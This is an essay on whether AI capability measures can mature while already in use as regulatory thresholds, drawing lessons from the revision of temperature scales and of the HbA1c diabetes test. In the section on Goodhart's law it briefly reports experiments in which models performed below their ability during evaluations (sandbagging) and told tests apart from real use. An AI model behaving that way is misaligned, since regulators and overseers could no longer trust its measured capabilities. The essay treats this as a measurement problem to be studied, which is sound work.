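# Can AI capability measures mature while they already serve as regulatory thresholds?

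## Why thresholds are set before their measures are ready

A threshold is the value of a measure at which a duty, ban, treatment or safeguard begins to apply. For example, a driver breaks the law above a certain speed, and a doctor starts treatment when a blood test result is above a certain level. Governments and companies now set thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are computer programs that turn inputs such as a question into outputs such as an answer. Most current models learned to do this from data. Some laws attach duties to models according to how much computing was used to train them, and several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has certain dangerous abilities.

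The measures these thresholds rely on are unfinished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped write, calls research on metrics for AI capabilities "immature and fragmented" and says many standard tests fail to measure the ability they are supposed to assess. Perrier (2025) is harsher, arguing in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement, and that nobody can properly compare different groups' results.

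Governments have little room to finish a measure of AI capability before writing the rule that uses it, though that would be the sensible order in most fields. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

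A numerical threshold lets a company know, before it trains or releases a model, whether a legal duty applies. If a legislature instead required "reasonable care" from the makers of "highly capable" models and let an agency decide case by case whom the words cover, companies would lack that notice, and the agency would still need some test of capability. But a numerical threshold also puts a measurement method into a law that is slow to amend, and researchers may want to replace that method within the year. All thresholds of this kind raise the question of whether the method can still improve once people depend on its results.

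### Validity, agreement and maturity

Regulators can rarely measure the harm that a model might make possible, which is what they care about, so they settle for a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the harm and is easier to measure. The quality of a proxy depends on two properties that people often confuse. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. Agreement is the degree to which different measurers, or repeated measurements, give the same result for the same thing.

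If a health service ranks patients' need for care by what it spent on each of them last year, any number of clerks working from the same accounts will produce nearly the same ranking. But the service spends little on patients who live far from any clinic, however ill they are, so every clerk will rank them near the bottom. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes spending as a flawed proxy for health need because people have unequal access to care. It also warns that several indicators may agree only because they share a bias.

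*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, takes its checks for validity from psychological testing. A test should cover the whole property, not just the part that is easy to measure. Its scores should correlate with some outside criterion and with scores on related tests, but not with measures of unrelated things. These checks require a definition of the property, and for AI that question remains open. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that an evaluator who reports an average score and one who estimates mastery of particular skills have defined capability differently, so their results are not directly comparable. If a test is half spelling and half causal reasoning, a model that gets all the spelling right and none of the reasoning scores 50%, and so does a model that does the reverse. A regulator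 worried about reasoning would want to treat the two models very differently.

A measure is mature when its validity and error are known, independent measurers get consistent results, and revisions to it are small relative to the margins that matter. Those margins depend on the use, so a measure may be mature for one threshold but not for another. For example, a correction that shifts every reading on a scale by half a gram makes no difference to a postal tariff but could cause a serious dosing error in a pharmacy.

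### The circle in any new measure

New measures begin in a poor state largely because there are no trusted values to check them against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls this the problem of nomic (law-like) measurement. NYU lecture notes on his 2004 book, *Inventing Temperature*, set out the problem in steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X that nobody can observe directly, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y, which requires a law of the form X = f(Y). But testing whether f has the right form requires values of X as well as Y, and nobody can measure X yet. With a thermometer, Y is the height of a liquid and X is the temperature; with an AI model, Y is a test score and X is the ability behind it. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's remark that before the first thermometer "there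 is no thermometer to settle that question".

Mukundan and colleagues use basic probability to show that more data of the same kind cannot establish how a hidden ability relates to test scores. Let *o* stand for everything observable, *z* for the hidden ability, and q(z | o) for an account of how the ability depends on the observations. The joint distribution is p(o) × q(z | o), and summing it over all values of *z* gives p(o) whatever q is. Two accounts that disagree entirely about the hidden ability can therefore fit the scores equally well. Deciding between them requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

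Chang proposes epistemic iteration as a solution, in which people start with an imperfect standard and repeatedly use its results to correct it. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he gives the example of the electron microscope. Its early users accepted it because its images matched those of good optical microscopes, then trusted it for detail that no optical microscope could show. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) extends the idea to all measurement, including tests of smell.

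The NYU notes illustrate the process with Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. One guesses a value xₙ, computes a better one as xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ), and repeats. For the square root of 2, where f(x) = x² − 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, so repeating the calculation corrects an inaccurate start. But a bad enough first guess may send the sequence away from the answer. Chang concedes that iteration in science also sometimes reaches a dead end, and researchers must then begin again from a new standard.

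The analogy is imperfect because anyone using Newton's method can compute f(x) at each step and see how far it is from zero, while a measurer without access to the true value has no such check. Chang accepts this and counts any gain in recognised virtues, such as consistency, precision or scope, as progress, without claiming that the measure has come closer to the truth. Isaac thinks this concedes too much. Early in the twentieth century, several procedures based on different theories gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Isaac takes such convergence as evidence of something stable in the world. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises the possibility that a common bias affects all the measurements.

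Agreement between test results matters to a regulator mainly when the tests are independent. If two laboratories run the same test questions with the same software, their agreement adds very little evidence. Agreement between a written test and a trial with human users would be much stronger evidence.

AI capability may also be too many-sided for any single scale. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt take this view of concepts such as poverty, which the same encyclopedia entry discusses. If it holds for AI capability, repeated corrections will not settle on one number, and regulators would do better with several narrower measures. Perrier adds that AI systems change with further training, so what is being measured may change from one measurement to the next.

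### Two kinds of error

Meanwhile the threshold is in force, and ordinary measurement error is enough to make it catch a case it should leave alone or miss one it should catch. Suppose a rule covers every object weighing 20 grams or more, and a scale's readings fall within one gram of the true weight 68% of the time, with errors that follow the usual bell curve. The scale will read 20 or more for a 19-gram object about 16% of the time, so the rule will wrongly cover it, and will read below 20 for a 21-gram object equally often, so the rule will miss it.

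The regulator can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose it adds a tolerance band, a margin within which a reading does not count as a breach, and acts only on readings of 21 grams or more. It now wrongly catches only about 2% of the 19-gram objects, but it misses half of the 21-gram objects. Better measurement can reduce both errors. If the regulator averages four independent readings and moves the line back to 20 grams, each error rate is about 2%. But if the scale consistently reads a gram low, repeated weighings will not reveal it.

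Errors from low validity, by contrast, can occur far from the threshold. The gravely ill patient on whom the health service spent nothing is at the bottom of the ranking, and more exact accounting would not change that.

Which error is worse depends on how much harm each does and who bears it. A company that is needlessly covered by an AI rule bears the expense of complying and has good reason to complain. When a rule misses a dangerous model, the public bears the risk, and nobody may notice the mistake until harm occurs. Regulators will therefore probably hear more about needless coverage than about missed models, regardless of how often each happens.

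### Goodhart's law and gaming

When a capability measure becomes a legal threshold, the owners of the systems it measures care about the result. The economist Charles Goodhart, of the Bank of England, wrote that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually repeat Goodhart's law more loosely, as the claim that a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for its number. The Back of Mind blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* objects to the loose version, since a central bank economist could hardly have opposed targets in general. The original claim is narrower and more useful here. A pattern that held while nobody acted on it may not hold once somebody does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that Goodhart's law covers several distinct failures, which arise when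 people push a metric so far that further improvement in it does no good or does harm.

The failure that matters most for thresholds is gaming, which means changing the measured value without changing the property it stands for. If the owner of the earlier 21-gram object weighs it five times and reports the lowest reading, the chance of escaping the rule rises from 16% to about 58%, though the object's weight hasn't changed. An official who sees only the reported number cannot distinguish this owner from one who complied by filing the object down to 19 grams.

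The people bound by a legal threshold know in advance where it is, gain from being on one side of it, and often run the test themselves. Laboratory measures rarely face this pressure. These people also have good reason to design products that score just below the threshold, where measurement error is most likely to put a product on the wrong side. The same test may therefore misclassify more products after a law adopts it than before. The test also becomes harder to correct, because any proposed correction would help some of them and hurt others.

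An AI company wants high scores in public rankings but low scores on tests where a high score would trigger costly safeguards. High scores can come from test questions that leaked into training data, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites both this leakage and Goodhart's law as reasons for caution. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulators may approve a system based on a worn-out or strategically designed test, although the system's real abilities and risks are quite different. Unlike a mercury column, an AI model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

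### How developers build and test a model

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns patterns from a large amount of data. Later training refines the model, in part through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

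A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations. Unlike a surveyor's mark, which stays useful for a long time, an AI benchmark can quickly become saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run to inform a decision about it. It may use benchmarks or other methods, such as trials with human users. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls current methods "often inconsistent" and reports that elicitation can improve performance as much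 as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Two competent testers could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Errors also tend to be underestimates, because too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

### Four questions for each case

Medicine, arms control, export licensing and car regulation have all had to revise a measure on which people already relied, and their experience is longer than that of AI. The cases differ so much in subject that a comparison needs the same questions throughout:

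1. What was the threshold for?
2. What was wrong with the measure?
3. How did the people responsible revise it?
4. What did the revision do to those bound by it?

Readers can easily misjudge from a rule's text whether its limit has become stricter or looser. If a new measurement method gives higher readings than the old one, keeping the same limit makes the rule stricter, and raising it may not make the rule any looser than before.

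## Temperature: a scale improved while in daily use

People have relied on thermometers for more than three centuries, and scientists have corrected the temperature scale many times in that period. The bodies that maintain the scale leave it to others to set their own thresholds, such as how hot a cannery must heat its food or how cold a pharmacy must keep a vaccine. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* covers the scale's early history.

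### The search for fixed points

To make two thermometers show the same numbers, a maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The NYU notes on Chang's book give 22 proposed fixed points from about 1600 to 1771, including a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

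Nobody could test the candidate fixed points with a thermometer, because building a thermometer required fixed points. Investigators started instead with bodily sensation and with thermoscopes, devices that have no numbered scale and indicate warming by the expansion of a fluid. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. People first trusted it because it mostly agreed with what they felt, and then used it to correct what they felt. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows that it has one temperature. Chang considers this an early round of epistemic iteration.

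Boiling water became a popular fixed point, but its temperature varies. When the Royal Society of London set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best instruments gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The committee could deal with two of the causes. Because air pressure changes the boiling point, the committee recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. It also recommended immersing the whole thermometer, because the mercury in the stem may be cooler than the mercury in the bulb.

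Another cause of variation in water's boiling point was harder to remove. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that water became more than a degree hotter between its first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air made it bubble early, and he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. The purified water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled. In 1812 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in glass and at 100.000 °C in metal, and that dropping iron filings into the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100.000 °C.

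Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher, preferred to hold the thermometer in the steam above the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that this worked. Even when water boiled at over 105 °C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. But around 1880 John Aitken found that steam free of dust could cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary laboratories all had dusty air and nobody had thought to filter it. Scientists had therefore used this standard successfully for about a century without knowing what kept it steady.

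### Choosing a liquid

Fixed points settle only two numbers on the scale. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water, divides the space between into equal degrees, and fills them with different liquids. Chang gives these readings for the three in the same surroundings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
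| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of mercury, alcohol and water can expand evenly with temperature, and finding out which one seems to require a thermometer that is already correct. De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would settle exactly halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. According to the NYU notes, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

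De Luc's method assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton disagreed and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, implied that they were cooler. Testing either man's theory required a trustworthy thermometer.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without a theory of heat. He asked only whether instruments of one type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. The test goes as follows:

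1. Build several thermometers of one type, varying something that should not matter, such as the kind of glass.
2. Mark all of them at the same fixed points.
3. Expose them to the same heat and compare their readings.
4. Reject the type if the readings differ by more than the intended use can tolerate.

This does not require knowing the true temperature, because a body cannot have two temperatures at once. If one thermometer reads 354 and another reads 360 for the same body, at least one is wrong. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, and concedes that neither logic nor experience can prove it.

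Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer, which infers temperature from the pressure of trapped air, read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. The two mercury thermometers differed by only 0.6 degrees at 150 °C, so a test over a narrow range could easily have missed the problem. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled at about three-quarters of the other's pressure, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

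The test can rule out a type of instrument but cannot prove one correct. Air thermometers that all read five degrees too high at 300 °C would pass. Two types might both pass yet disagree with each other, or no type might pass. Granados Mateo therefore credits Regnault with showing only that air thermometers were more consistent than competing types.

Regnault's apparatus also contained mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for the air in its connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held too little air for an error there to matter much, and because Regnault was testing the final readings rather than each step that produced them. A flawed instrument can therefore help to build a better one if its errors have little effect on the result. AI evaluators could check their results in the same way now, for example by rewording a test's questions while keeping their difficulty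 the same and seeing whether a model's score changes.

### A theoretical meaning for the number

Regnault's work left the scale dependent on the behaviour of one substance, air. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", although he thought it close enough for practical purposes. He wanted a definition that did not refer to any particular substance.

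Thomson based his scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the temperature drop over which a unit of heat always yields the same work in a perfect engine. This would have changed everyday readings considerably. The NYU notes reproduce a comparison in which 50 °C on the air thermometer became 53.3 on Thomson's scale, and 200 °C became 180.4.

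James Joule then persuaded Thomson that an engine converts some of its heat into work, whereas Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through. In 1854 Thomson gave a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot body's temperature is four-thirds of the cold body's, measured from absolute zero. Thomson adopted a relationship, suggested by Joule, that brought the new scale close to the air thermometer. The new definition of temperature changed readings very little, because the two scales differed by at most about 0.04 degrees between freezing and boiling, and by about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

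Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition still needed a practical method. An ideal gas, whose particles do not attract each other, would give the absolute temperature exactly. Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cooled when forced through a narrow opening, which showed how far each gas departed from the ideal. But they had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the correction relied on the scale it was meant to correct.

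The physicist Hugh Callendar and the chemist Henri Le Chatelier later showed how to handle this circle by repeated correction. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is a small correction for air:

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Calculating T requires φ, which depends on T. One can start with the air thermometer's reading, calculate φ, use it to correct the temperature, and repeat. At 100 °C and standard pressure, φ is about 0.00046. An error of one degree in the starting value changes the corrected temperature by only about 3φ, or 0.0014 degrees, so the starting error almost disappears after one round. Chang notes that the corrections must shrink for each gas, and that the results for different gases must agree.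 Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction.

### Four international scales

Gas thermometers are slow and difficult to use, so governments agreed on international scales that were more practical for laboratories. Each scale assigned numbers to a set of fixed points, specified instruments and gave formulas for the temperatures in between. These scales approximated absolute temperature without redefining it.

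*Temperature Scales from the early days of thermometry to the 21st century* (Quinn, 2004) describes how long it took to agree on the first general scale. An 1887 scale based on hydrogen covered only −25 to 100 °C. National laboratories began negotiating a wider one in 1911, war prevented a meeting planned for 1914, and governments adopted a scale in 1927. They called it provisional and asked for a conference to settle it, but the conference never met, and the scale stayed in force until 1948.

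The 1927 scale used a platinum resistance thermometer up to 660 °C and a thermocouple above that. The resistance thermometer relies on the change in a metal's electrical resistance, and the thermocouple on a voltage between two metals. At the freezing point of aluminium, the resistance thermometer read just above 660 °C and the thermocouple just below it, so the reading was outside the permitted range of each instrument. The 1948 revision closed this gap by moving the changeover between them to about 630 °C. It also replaced the radiation formula for very high temperatures.

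An amendment in 1960 changed the calibration points but not the temperature values. *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1989), the official text from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), therefore classifies the 1960 scale as an amended form of the 1948 scale rather than a new one. Users could tell from a scale's name whether their temperature values had changed.

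The 1968 revision did move them, enough for many users to notice. It extended the scale down to 13.81 kelvins (about −259 °C), added six fixed points and adjusted the values to bring them closer to absolute temperature. But Quinn reports that further measurements later showed the 1948 scale to be the better approximation in some ranges, so the revision had made those parts of the scale worse.

Mangum (1990), in *Special Report on the International Temperature Scale of 1990*, lists the defects that led to the replacement of the 1968 scale. It was inaccurate, and results were hard to reproduce between about 630 and 1064 °C, where it relied on the thermocouple. The 1990 scale dropped the thermocouple and used platinum resistance thermometers up to the freezing point of silver. The official value of that freezing point was 960.5 °C on the 1927 scale, then 960.8, 961.93 and 961.78 °C on the later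 ones.

The 1990 scale also ended the rule that water boils at exactly 100 °C. Scientists had fixed absolute zero at −273.15 °C, but better measurements showed that absolute zero would be −273.22 °C on a scale with exactly 100 degrees between freezing and boiling. By then it was too late to change the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, so the interval between freezing and boiling became 100 × 273.15/273.22, or about 99.974 degrees.

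Adoption was quick after two decades of research. A specialist committee completed the text in September 1989, and its parent body, the CIPM, approved it two weeks later. *The International Temperature Scale of 1990* (1989), the CIPM's formal recommendation, set 1 January 1990 as the date the new scale would replace the 1968 scale.

### Converting old readings

The official text of the 1990 scale included a table of differences from the 1968 scale. *Conversion of temperatures and thermodynamic properties* (Goldberg and Weir, 1992) rearranged these figures so that users could look up an old reading directly, and added tables for the 1927 and 1948 scales. Such a table is a conversion rule, a published way to turn values from an old method into values from a new one. Car regulators have also used conversion rules when changing a test.

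Suppose a chemist recorded a boiling point of 104.000 °C in 1985, on the 1968 scale. The table lists a correction of −0.026 at 100 °C and −0.028 at 110 °C. Since 104 is four-tenths of the way from 100 to 110, the correction is −0.026 − (0.4 × 0.002), or about −0.027. The same boiling point on the 1990 scale is 103.973 °C.

A threshold needs the same care. If a rule from the 1970s requires a steriliser to reach 100 °C, and nobody changes the number, the steriliser must now get 0.026 degrees hotter than before. To keep the rule equally strict, a legislature would have to change the number to 99.974 °C. The difference hardly matters for a steriliser, but Mangum describes laboratories where it does. They keep standard electrical resistors in constant-temperature baths because a resistor's value depends on its temperature. To keep that value the same, a laboratory has to leave the bath alone and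 record its temperature on the new scale, since adjusting the bath to show the old number would change the resistance.

Most users could ignore the revision because the corrections were smaller than their measurement errors. Goldberg and Weir found that only the most accurate results needed to be examined. The corrections were larger at higher temperatures, where a reading of 800 °C on the 1948 scale became about 801 °C. The scale was therefore mature for most uses, but not all.

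The conversion table contained errors too. Eight laboratories remeasured the differences between 630 and 1064 °C and found values up to 0.32 degrees away from the official ones. The table that NIST, the US standards institute, now publishes uses corrections from 1994 in most of that range. Goldberg and Weir also advise scientists to convert their original readings and repeat the analysis, because adjusting a finished result can carry over distortions from the earlier calculation. Scientists can do this only if they kept the original readings.

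Some formulas also still use old scales. *What is the difference in temperature expressions between IPTS-68 and ITS-90?*, a note from the ocean-instrument maker Sea-Bird, explains that the definitions of salinity, density and sound velocity still use the 1968 scale. The company's software converts readings from the 1990 scale to the 1968 scale by multiplying them by 1.00024.

The 1990 scale also has known errors. Fischer, DePodesta and colleagues reviewed the available measurements and published estimates of how far the scale departs from absolute temperature. Scientists who need the best available value can apply these estimates without every other user having to change at once.

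### Something real, or only a coherent practice?

Philosophers disagree about what this success proves. Isaac counts Chang among the coherentists, who hold that a measurement succeeds when instruments, theories and practices fit together. In their view, nobody can compare the result with the world independently of these.

The history of furnace temperatures gives this view some support. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. He used the expansion of silver to link his scale to Fahrenheit's and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 °F. This put the melting point of gold at 5,237 °F, whereas the modern value is about 1,948 °F. Rival methods put it between about 1,300 and 2,600 °F. Chang argues in the NYU notes that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

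Isaac replies that agreement between numbers is harder to arrange than agreement between categories. Scientists can redefine "planet" to exclude Pluto, but they cannot decide that 101.2 is close to 100.0 when they need precision to a tenth of a degree. If repeated measurements converge as methods improve, the world must be stable enough to allow it. Under "fixed-point realism", Isaac therefore claims only that successful measurements reveal stable points and the distances between them, whatever theory explains them.

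Convergence is good evidence that something stable lies behind the readings, but it does not identify what that is. The steam point, for example, was stable in every ordinary laboratory partly because of dust in the air. How much this matters to a regulator depends on the threshold's purpose. A coherent measure is enough to treat companies alike and tell them where they stand, but protecting the public also requires a valid one.

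### Advantages that AI regulators lack

Temperature measurement was easier to correct, partly because a glassmaker in Choisy-le-Roi gained nothing if a thermometer read 360.5 °C rather than 354.0 °C. The disagreements Regnault found between thermometers therefore came from the instruments themselves. When two AI evaluations disagree, the cause may instead be gaming or sandbagging.

The property also stayed the same while people learned to measure it. Water boils under the same conditions now as it did in 1776, so later scientists could repeat De Luc's experiments and find what he had missed. But AI developers withdraw old models, so an evaluator with a better test may be unable to run it on the model an earlier decision was about.

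Finally, the work was slow. More than 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Thomson's second definition, and the 1968 scale remained in force for over two decades, although researchers began trying to improve it almost at once. Its users could wait because its errors were small for most purposes and did not grow. An AI benchmark can become saturated within a year or two, which leaves far less time for each round of correction.

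## The HbA1c blood test: one treatment limit, a changing laboratory method

Corrections to the temperature scale were small enough for most users to ignore, but the change to HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to manage diabetes, was not. Around 2000, chemists developed a better method for the test, which gave readings about 1.7 percentage points lower near the usual treatment target. That was more than the one-point difference over which doctors were already changing patients' treatment.

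In diabetes the body makes too little insulin or responds poorly to it, so sugar builds up in the blood and over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Blood sugar rises and falls through the day, so a single reading is a poor guide to a patient's usual level. HbA1c is a better guide. It forms when glucose, the main sugar in blood, attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The test measures the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached. English and Lenters-Westra, in *HbA1c method performance*, put the life of a red cell at about 106 days, so the result reflects average blood sugar over that period, with the last 30 to 60 days counting most.

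### Different laboratories, different values

Strictly, HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at the start of the molecule's beta chain. Early methods could not isolate it. Many laboratories used ion-exchange chromatography, which separates molecules by electric charge and plots them as a row of peaks. They took the size of one peak as the amount of HbA1c, although that peak also included other substances with a similar charge. Another method, affinity chromatography, measured haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere on the molecule, so it usually gave a higher value. Miedema (2004) reports in *Towards worldwide standardisation of HbA1c determination* that laboratories very often presented this value as HbA1c.

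They also had no common reference sample for checking their instruments. English and Lenters-Westra report that results for the same blood varied between laboratories by more than 20%. If the differences followed a bell curve, then for blood with an average reading of 7%, about a third of laboratories would have reported less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%.

For a while this did little harm. Doctors used the test to follow one patient over time, and a laboratory that always read high would still show whether the patient was improving. Miedema points out that this use required the test to be repeatable but not accurate. Accuracy became important once a clinical trial linked particular values to patients' health.

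### The trial behind the 7% target

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) tested whether keeping blood sugar close to normal prevents the long-term damage of type 1 diabetes, the form that always requires insulin. Its results appeared in *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993). The researchers randomly assigned 1,441 patients to conventional treatment, with one or two insulin injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with frequent blood sugar checks and either an insulin pump or at least three injections a day. They followed the patients for an average of 6.5 years.

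Intensive treatment cut the risk of retinopathy, or damage to the retina, by 76% among patients whose eyes were healthy at the start, and slowed the disease by 54% among those who already had mild retinopathy. But intensively treated patients also had two to three times as many episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. NIDDK's *Blood Glucose Control Studies for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the trial ended a year early because the benefit was so clear. Diabetes Self-Management's *Diabetes Control and Complications Trial* gives HbA1c as 7.2% in the intensive group and 8.9% in the conventional group.

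Doctors then adopted a target of 7%, and guidelines advised a change of therapy above 8%. The trial had not compared 7% with nearby targets such as 6.5% or 7.5%. The risk of complications rose smoothly with HbA1c, so the target was a judgement about how much hypoglycaemia to accept in return for healthier eyes and kidneys. The trial had also measured HbA1c with one laboratory method, an ion-exchange technique called Bio-Rex 70, so a doctor whose local laboratory used another method could not tell whether a patient's 7% was equivalent to the trial's 7%.

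### Matching the trial's values

A committee of American clinical chemists began work on this problem in April 1993. Miedema notes that it judged the trial's method unsuitable as a permanent reference because nobody could prepare a pure standard for it. The committee recommended it as an interim reference anyway. NGSP's *Background* explains that a follow-up study was still running the trial's equipment, so other laboratories could compare their results with it at once. NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, started in 1996 to carry out the plan.

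Sending every laboratory the same calibration sample had failed for some methods, because processed samples can behave differently from fresh blood. NGSP therefore worked with manufacturers, who adjusted their instruments until the results on fresh blood agreed with those of a network of laboratories. The network matched its own results to those of a central laboratory that kept running the trial's method. Randie Little of NGSP describes the current certification test in a talk published by the test maker QuidelOrtho. A manufacturer measures 40 blood samples, and at least 36 results must fall within 5% of the network's.

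English and Lenters-Westra report that disagreement between laboratories fell from over 20% to about 3.5%. If laboratories' average result for a blood sample were 7%, about two-thirds of them would now report between roughly 6.8% and 7.2%. English and Lenters-Westra warn, however, that manufacturers usually earn certificates under ideal conditions, often with one instrument and one batch of chemicals. Surveys of ordinary laboratories are a harder test. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals in the Diagnosis of Endocrine Disorders* reports that one such survey, of 2,166 laboratories in 17 European countries, found little overall bias but some remaining variation.

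All this improved agreement between instruments without changing the chemistry of the test. If the trial's method counted something other than HbA1c, every certified instrument now reproduced that error.

### A purer method and lower numbers

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) set out to measure HbA1c itself. Its working group first defined the molecule and prepared pure samples of haemoglobin with and without the attached glucose. In the new reference method, an enzyme cuts a short fragment from the start of each beta chain. The laboratory separates these fragments from the rest and counts how many carry glucose. The IFCC's member societies approved the method in 2001.

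It gave lower values because it left out the other substances under the old peak. To find out how the two scales were related, the IFCC and NGSP networks measured the same pooled blood samples in a series of comparisons between 2001 and 2003. The results lay very close to a straight line, which NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives as the master equation, with both values in per cent:

NGSP = 0.9148 × IFCC + 2.152

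This is a conversion rule, like the difference tables for temperature scales. Subtracting 2.152 from an old reading and dividing by 0.9148 gives the new one, so 6.5% becomes about 4.8%, 7.0% becomes 5.3%, and 8.0% becomes 6.4%. A patient at 8.0% on the old scale, on the edge of needing different treatment, would therefore have seemed comfortably within the 7% target. If doctors had adopted the new method and kept the number 7%, they would have tolerated levels of about 8.6% on the old scale.

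There was good evidence that the new scale was also more valid. For the trial's data, Miedema gives average blood sugar, in millimoles per litre, as 1.98 × HbA1c − 4.29. On that line, blood with no sugar would still have an HbA1c of about 2.2%, which makes no chemical sense. With the same data on the IFCC scale, the line becomes 1.84 × HbA1c − 0.01, which passes almost exactly through zero. The master equation came from comparing blood samples, without blood sugar measurements, so it could easily have failed this check. However, the check extends both lines well beyond any living patient's values.

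### Which number should doctors see?

Miedema, who chaired the IFCC's working group, wanted doctors to use the new percentages and learn new limits. He proposed a goal of 5% and changing therapy above 6%. These equal about 6.7% and 7.6% on the old scale by the master equation, so rounding would have made both limits stricter without any new evidence about patients.

Others feared that patients would relax when they saw lower numbers. *2010 Consensus Statement on the Worldwide Standardization of the Hemoglobin A1c Measurement* (Hanas and John, 2010) mentions the concern that lower percentages might worsen some patients' blood sugar control. Defenders of the old scale also argued that it was familiar and that its values related directly to the trials. Its opponents replied that the old percentages were easy to confuse with blood sugar readings, which many countries also express in numbers like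 6.8 (Florkowski, Crooke and Reed, 2013, *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit*).

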